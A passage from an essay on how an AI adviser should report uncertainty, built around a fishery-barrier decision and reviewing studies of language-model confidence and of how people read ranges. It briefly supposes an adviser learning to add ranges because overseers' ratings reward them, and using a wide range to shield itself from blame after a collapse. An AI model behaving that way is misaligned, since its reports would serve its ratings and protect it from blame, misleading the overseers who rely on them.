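Much of this benefit comes from having five adapters rather than from treating them as a credal set. Each method skipped the fifth of questions for which its uncertainty was highest. With Google's Gemma-2-9B on CoQA, the credal method then got 85.0 percent right, compared with 84.5 percent for a simple average of the same adapters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with a passage supplied, the average got 92.0 percent and the credal method 91.5. The credal bounds had a clearer advantage in detecting wrong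 passages, with an AUROC of 0.88 on the same TriviaQA questions, compared with 0.72 for the best score based on averaging.

The five adapters can agree without good evidence, because they share one underlying model and a mistake in that model can remain in all of them. If the model's training texts left out slow declines in fish stocks, all five might give a low probability of collapse. The range also depends on the number of adapters, since adding one can widen it but never narrow it.

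In another test, Gemma's adapters settled on a single response to 97 percent of harmful requests, compared with 38 percent of harmless ones. They agreed more on the harmful requests because safety training had taught them all to refuse. A narrow range therefore shows that the adapters agree, but it doesn't explain why.

Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) use the term "credal set" differently in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*. They collected ten human stories for each of 500 writing prompts and scored how much the ten differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. Each prompt produced a point with three coordinates, and the "credal set" is the smallest convex shape containing all the points. They built similar shapes from 100,000 stories by four small models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best match between a model's shape and the human one was 0.434.

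These sets contain scores for variety, not probabilities of events, so they can't supply lower probabilities. The study still gives reason for caution about ranges built from repeated runs. Sampling settings, which control how freely a model departs from its most likely words, accounted for between 39 and 72 percent of the measured variation in each model's scores. If an adviser's range came from repeated runs, someone might widen or narrow it by changing a setting, without learning anything about the fish.

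### Choices between urns

An AI adviser may also have its own attitude to unknown odds. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) offered several open models a version of Ellsberg's choice between two urns. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball from either urn won the same prize, such as $30. The researchers varied the prize and the order of the two options.

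Most of the models chose the urn with known odds almost every time, a much stronger preference than people typically show. One version of Olmo3-7B chose mostly by the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem indifferent between the urns. When all the odds were known, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B came close to maximizing expected winnings, provided it reasoned before answering.

In the sample prompt, only red wins, so a model that thought red was less likely in the unknown urn would also choose the known one. Without a matching bet on black, the results show a strong preference for known odds but not Ellsberg's contradiction.

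The preference also changed with the model's simulated mood. A prompt telling Qwen3-4B to act sad made it slightly more likely to choose the known urn, but altering its internal activity to represent sadness made it less likely to do so. An authority would not want its choice of barrier to depend on the emotional tone of an official's question.

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) instead measures how reliably a model chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Helzner assumes that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e*^(*αη*), where *η* is the option's expected utility. If *α* is 0, the model chooses at random, and as *α* grows, it chooses the best option more reliably. The model's beliefs and utilities are unknown, so Helzner estimates them and *α* from the same choices.

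Helzner gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet two tasks, choosing among urn gambles and choosing which insurance claims to investigate. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is. On the urn gambles, GPT-4o's estimated *α* fell from 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. If two gambles differ by 0.05 in expected utility, this means GPT-4o would choose the better one 99.6 percent of the time at the lowest temperature and about 93 percent at the highest. GPT-4o showed a similar decline on the insurance claims.

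Claude showed no clear trend on either task. But on the insurance claims, the experiment could reliably detect only changes in *α* of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, which is enough to halve Claude's average.

Some of the urns had unknown contents, but Helzner does not claim to test for ambiguity aversion. The method assigns each gamble one set of probabilities. If a model avoided unknown urns, the method could represent this as a belief that those urns were less likely to pay. A high *α* would then be compatible with strong ambiguity aversion, so the authority couldn't use it to rule out hidden caution.

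### Questions with no settled answer

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, uses a benchmark of 79 questions to test whether models recognize Knightian uncertainty. The questions fall into four groups: forecasts of events without precedent, puzzles about invented facts, ethical dilemmas, and games against opponents of unknown type. One question is whether trade within Africa will exceed 30 percent of the continent's total trade by 2030.

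The main experiment used 31 of these questions, along with 14 control questions on arithmetic and known probabilities. An answer to any of the 31 counted as correct only if it said the matter can't be determined. Seven models answered every question five times at each of five lengths of reasoning, from an immediate answer to about 15 steps or an open-ended chain. That produced 7,875 responses.

Asking models for reasoning lowered their accuracy on the Knightian questions by about 17 percentage points, with a 95 percent credible interval of 8 to 26. The control questions showed no such loss. The effect was clear in the mid-sized and larger open models and less certain in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the two weakest models showed either no effect or the opposite one. In a pilot study, Mistral-7B always answered that a question about a business consortium had no determinate answer when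 it replied immediately, but it always gave a definite answer when the prompt asked for any reasoning.

Bogdan's explanation is that extra reasoning adds noise when a model can't tell which of its inferences are reliable. An adviser that reasons its way to an unjustified definite answer would be a problem, but the marking also penalizes some good answers. A forecaster who put the chance of the African trade target at between 5 and 20 percent could reasonably answer "no", but would get no credit. So reasoning may sometimes lower the score by helping the model reach a justified opinion.

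One of the puzzles defines a "fnobel" as a sequence in which each term *aₖ* is followed by one no larger than *aₖ*(1 + 1/*k*), and asks whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on is a fnobel of order 1. The sequence meets that condition at every step, so "yes" is a reasonable answer, though the definition never explains "order". In the pilot, longer reasoning led Mistral-7B to say more often that the question couldn't be settled, and Bogdan counts this as recognizing the uncertainty.

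For the fishery, "cannot be determined" would be a poor report because it omits the range of 0.1 to 0.6, which is narrow enough to show that the smaller barrier is better than no barrier. A better benchmark would let models answer with a range and mark down both false precision and needless vagueness.

### What a test on plans would need

None of these six studies tests a model's stated range of probabilities for a plan's consequences against what happened. Bogdan's forecasts come closest in subject, but the models had to choose from a list of answers. The test of 30 confidence groups comes closest in method, but it used multiple-choice questions, and its intervals were calculated from adapters rather than stated by a model. The newest models tested date from 2025.

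Researchers could adapt the letter puzzle by building simulated fisheries, each with a proposed barrier and a known chance of collapse. Giving the adviser more surveys should generally narrow its range. Larger year-to-year changes in fish numbers should not by themselves widen the range if the adviser has enough records to show the pattern. The researchers could also count how often the true chance fell inside the stated range, which would reveal the overconfidence that AUROC misses.

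For real plans, they could use decisions whose results became known after the model's training ended, and compare the number of collapses with the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. They should ask about the plans in several different orders, because in Helzner's early trials, as in the Olmo3 results, models favoured options because of their position in the list. They should also ask separately for the difference between each pair of plans, because the ranges for the individual plans don't determine it.

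## What overseers learn from a number and from a range

Suppose the authority's rules allow the full barrier only if the probability of a collapse is at most 0.4. The adviser reports 0.35, so the plan passes. But the authority can't tell from this figure how much evidence supports it.

An adviser who reports a probability of 0.35 might have long records from many closely similar estuaries that put it between 0.34 and 0.36. Or 0.35 might be only the midpoint between two models, one fitted to old catch records that gives 0.1 and another that allows for warmer springs and gives 0.6.

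| | Well-supported estimate | Barely supported estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Point probability | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Range | 0.34 to 0.36 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Does it meet the limit of 0.4? | Yes, throughout the range | Only in part of the range |
| Could a better model reverse the approval? | No | Yes, if it gives a figure near 0.6 |

An authority given only the point probabilities would approve the barrier in both cases. With the ranges, it would see that research into the two models could change the second decision. It would also have to decide whether the limit applies to the top of the range, in which case the plan fails, or to some other figure. It should settle this, as it should its decision rule, before it sees a report.

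Bradley warns that over-precise probabilities can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports and encourage people to look for the best plan too early.

The economist Charles Manski has a similar complaint about policy analysis, which he calls "incredible certitude". *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (Recht, 2026) discusses his criticism of officials who publish forecasts without saying how uncertain they are. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills before the US Congress would cost. Manski argues that when the office assessed a health care bill in 2017, it could have published a low figure and a high one, with a 10 percent chance that the true result would fall below the low figure and a 10 percent chance that it would exceed the high one.

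That would have been an improvement, but those two figures come from a single probability distribution. A reader who doubted the distribution would also need to know how much the figures would change under another one.

### What a range can hide

Ranges can mislead too. An adviser with a credence of 0.2 might report only "0.1 to 0.6" and so withhold its most useful piece of information. At 0.2 the full barrier is 28 points better than the smaller one, but a cautious authority that saw only the range might well build the smaller one.

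A wide range also protects the adviser, which can point to the 0.6 if the fishery collapses.

Readers can also choose the end of the range that suits them. A construction firm might quote the 10 percent and a fishing association the 60 percent, and neither would be misquoting the report. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's worldviews affected which values inside an ambiguous range they took to be more likely. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for skill with numbers and general reasoning ability, but it was weaker when the correct interpretation was clear. An adviser should therefore say whether it thinks the middle of its range is more likely than the ends, or has no view.

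### A number and how far it might move

Defenders of point probabilities can distinguish the two reports of 0.35 without using a range. Gregory Lewis explains how in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2023). Someone who puts the chance of a famine at 12 percent could report that figure and add that another five hours of work would probably move it by 6 percentage points. People can later check whether such estimates move as much as expected. The forecaster shouldn't call the famine "pretty unlikely" or round the figure to 10 percent, which would introduce an error of a sixth into any later calculation that uses it.

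For the well-supported estimate, the adviser could write "0.35, and I don't expect more research on estuaries to move it by more than 0.01". For the other estimate, it could write "0.35, but it would be 0.1 or 0.6 if we knew which model was right". The second report gives both ends of the range, a best guess and a reason to do more research. If 0.35 really is the adviser's best guess, the authority learns more from this report than from the range alone.

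The sentence also commits the adviser to weights on the two models, though the adviser may have no basis for them. A consistent forecaster's credence equals the average of the credences it expects to have later, so a reader can work out that the adviser considers the two models equally likely to be right.

An estimate can also be unlikely to change for a bad reason. Suppose the models differ only in how the fish would cope with much warmer water decades from now, which early surveys can't test. If asked how much ten years of research into the models would change its estimate of 0.35, the adviser could truthfully answer "hardly at all", just as it would for the well-supported estimate. As a partial remedy, Lewis suggests saying what a better forecaster might conclude. The adviser could write "0.35, but a well-informed panel might say anything from 0.1 to 0.6".

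Evidence about a particular fishery can change even a well-supported estimate of its chance of collapse. A poor count of young fish, three times as likely if collapse is coming as if it isn't, would raise an estimate of 0.35 to about 0.62, however well supported it was. An adviser that calls its estimate firm or fragile should therefore name the evidence that would or wouldn't change it much.

The public may also take a number to mean more than its author intended. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that when an expert gives a probability, most people assume it came from a well-understood procedure, as rain forecasts and surgery odds do. A client whose financial adviser put the chance of ruin at 0.05 percent would be angry to learn that the figure was a guess, even an honest one.

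Valentine's post considers four alternatives to a bare number for AI researchers who estimate the risk of human extinction. They could explain that no good model exists and then give the number, but people will quote the number alone. They could use words such as "small but serious", which loses the estimate. They could quote a survey of researchers, which isn't their own view. Or they could say only that the risk is far too high, which conveys very little.

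Careful phrasing can reduce the first problem. "One model gives 10 percent and another gives 60 percent" is harder to quote misleadingly than "35 percent" with an explanation two pages later.

### Trust in figures with ranges

Officials sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third instead added that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average ratings across all three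 topics, on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Estimate only | With a numerical range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

In pooled data from the first four experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, a numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. A verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. In the third experiment, a range alone, "between 17,000 and 215,000", significantly reduced trust in the number, but a range with a central estimate, "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", did not.

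Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17 percent of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and some also read a range of 10 to 34 percent. The range slightly reduced trust in the figure but not in its source. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, found similarly small effects for projections of future deaths. In both studies, unquantified caveats reduced trust more than ranges did. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment in which people expressed less trust in scientists after reading a range for future COVID-19 deaths than after reading a single figure.

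These results are reassuring about whether people trust ranges, but they don't show that people understand them. Readers ought to rely less on a number when it is more uncertain. In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people didn't see a number as clearly more uncertain when its range was twice as wide, or less uncertain when it was half as wide. An authority might likewise react to "0.1 to 0.6" much as it would to "0.3 to 0.4". The adviser can prevent this by explaining what the width means for the decision, for example that which barrier is better depends on which value in the range is used.

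### Ranges in intelligence forecasts

The barrier report is more like a forecast of a single event than an unemployment figure. Dieckmann (2007), in *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, gave people mock reports about possible terrorist attacks. Each included a written summary of the evidence, and most also gave a probability of 1, 5 or 10 percent. People saw this probability either as a single figure or as a best estimate within a range, such as 5 percent with a low of 1 and a high of 10.

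Readers made little use of the probabilities. In one study of 87 people, only 39 percent gave likelihood ratings that rose consistently with the stated probability, and about a third didn't rate an attack with a stated probability of 10 percent as more likely than one with 1 percent. Their judgments of how credible and coherent the written evidence was affected their ratings about twice as much as the stated probability did. Those judgments had a smaller effect among people who saw a range.

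This suggests that an adviser could mislead an authority with honest probabilities. If it described the collapse in vivid detail and the fishery's survival in one dull sentence, readers might remember the story and ignore the figures. The report should therefore give the reasons for both ends of the range in similar detail.

In another study, 81 people learned that an attack had killed more than 900 people, and then read a forecast that analysts had supposedly written three weeks earlier. On average, they blamed the analysts less when the forecast included a range (4.14 on an 11-point scale) than when it gave a plain probability (5.05) or a probability worded as the analysts' confidence (4.78). The difference in blame could be due to chance, but people found the analysts clearly more credible with a range (6.55) than with a plain probability (5.23) or the confidence wording (5.77). *The Effects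 of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) also reports less blame and more credibility for ranges in hindsight.

It may be partly fair to blame analysts less when they give ranges, because the ranges included higher probabilities of an attack that did happen. But people also blamed analysts less for "5 percent, at most 10" (3.70) than for a plain 10 percent (4.85). If developers trained an adviser on overseers' ratings, it might learn to add ranges because they make it look better.

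None of these readers saw a range without a point estimate. The studies therefore support adding a range to a point estimate, but are weaker evidence about replacing the estimate with a range.

### People reading an AI system's confidence

Recent experiments with AI systems have mostly used a single level of confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half the versions of the answer were wrong. Some screenshots also indicated the chatbot's confidence, for example with "85%" or "30%".

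People rated low-confidence answers as almost as accurate as high-confidence ones (3.62 versus 3.77 on a five-point scale). Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, although those who had seen high confidence lost more trust.

Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason for the weak effect. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. Overseers could be confused in the same way if an adviser reported "35 percent" without saying "chance of collapse within 50 years."

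A probability may still help people catch mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several ways of presenting an AI system's answers to reasoning problems. People who saw a predicted probability recovered from 37.5 percent of the system's errors, while people who read a language model's explanation recovered from 16.2 percent. The probability group also agreed less often with the system's correct answers (75.8 percent versus 84.2 percent). Its overall accuracy was the highest of any group, but the study reports these comparisons only descriptively, so chance may account for some of the gaps.

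Explaining an AI system's uncertainty may do little to correct the impression left by a bare number. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment with about 200 people, who were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the system's certainty was high. An explanation of the system's uncertainty had no effect on their confidence. But officials who have months to study a report may use the explanation better than volunteers who answer a series of short questions.

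### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors one scale for how likely an outcome is and another for how much confidence a finding deserves. On the likelihood scale in its 2010 guidance, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66 percent, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66 percent, and "unlikely" at most 33 percent. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and doesn't use probabilities. Authors choose a confidence level by judging how much good evidence they have and how well it agrees.

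Many readers misunderstand the likelihood words. They tend to take "very likely" to mean 65 to 75 percent. A table of definitions does little to help, because few people consult it. In one online survey, participants clicked the link to the table only one time in eight. Printing the percentages beside the words works better.

The confidence scale has a different problem, because it combines the amount of evidence with the level of agreement. "Medium confidence" can describe a few studies that agree or many that conflict. For the fishery, more surveys might help in the first case, while in the second it might be more useful to examine why the existing surveys differ.

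The two scales would also fit the adviser's range badly, because 0.1 to 0.6 covers most of "unlikely" and most of "about as likely as not". An author who started from the midpoint, 0.35, would write "about as likely as not, low confidence", and readers wouldn't learn that 0.1 is defensible.

Bradley describes a more flexible scheme by the climate researchers Milind Kandlikar, James Risbey and Suraje Dessai. Authors give the most precise answer they can from a list of five: a full probability distribution, upper and lower bounds, an order of magnitude, the direction of change, or an admission of ignorance. An adviser following this scheme would give bounds for the fishery and could still give an exact probability for something it understood better, such as next year's spring tides.

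### What developers ask their models to say

AI developers' published rules are less detailed. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks them to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant, and not to convey more or less confidence than they have. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It suggests phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" when a model has a leading guess that could well be wrong.

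The ranking makes sense for factual questions, but neither "0.35" nor "0.1 to 0.6" will prove simply right or wrong. Anthropic's rule applies more directly, because it would forbid an adviser to present a midpoint as a firm belief or to use a range to conceal a firm belief. It doesn't settle what an adviser with no definite credence should report.

Hedging phrases are also a poor way to tell an overseer about uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues found that adding "estimated" or "around" didn't make readers see a figure as more uncertain. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models take words for probability to mean higher probabilities than people do. If an AI adviser called a collapse "unlikely", the authority might therefore imagine a smaller danger than the adviser meant. Developers could avoid both problems by asking for figures whenever someone will use the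 answer to make a decision.

### A report on the barrier

Recht's more basic objection to error bars is that the probability attached to them depends on modelling choices nobody can verify, and forecasters can't put a further error bar on those choices. Recht also doubts that intervals change many policy decisions, and thinks people would rather know what to do if the forecast is wrong and how to recover. The adviser's range has the same weakness, since both models behind it could be wrong. A good report should therefore mention what the models omit and how the authority could respond to a bad surprise.

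Suppose the authority can pay for two surveys of young fish. Each has a 0.6 probability of a poor count if collapse is coming and 0.2 if it isn't, and neither survey's errors affect the other's. The adviser has no definite credence. It could write:

| Item | Adviser's report |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the fishery collapse within 50 years? The probability is the same for all three plans. |
| Range | I can defend any probability from 10 to 60 percent. I have no reason to think the middle of this range is more likely than the ends. |
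| Best guess | None. I can't say which of my two models deserves more trust. |
| Grounds | A model of past catches gives 10 percent, but it ignores warming. A model that includes warmer springs gives 60 percent, but it relies on few observations. |
| Plans | The smaller barrier is better than no barrier throughout the range, by at least 4 points. The full barrier could be up to 46 points better than the smaller one or 44 points worse. They tie at about 36 percent. |
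| Your limit of 40 percent | The range extends to both sides of it, so I can't say whether the full barrier qualifies. |
| What would narrow the range | Two good counts of young fish would change it to 3 to 27 percent, and the full barrier would then qualify and be the best plan. Two poor counts would change it to 50 to 93 percent. That would rule out the full barrier, but building nothing might then be better than the smaller one. One good and one poor count would leave your choice open. The chance that the counts agree is 58 to 66 percent. |
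| What I may have missed | Neither model includes fish diseases or changes in fishing law. Either could put the true risk outside my range. |
| If things go wrong | Several poor counts in a row would be the earliest warning. You could still cut catches at that point. You could also enlarge the smaller barrier later, but removing the full one would be very expensive. |

If the adviser did have a credence of 0.35, it should replace "None" with "35 percent, though I trust the two models about equally and they disagree".
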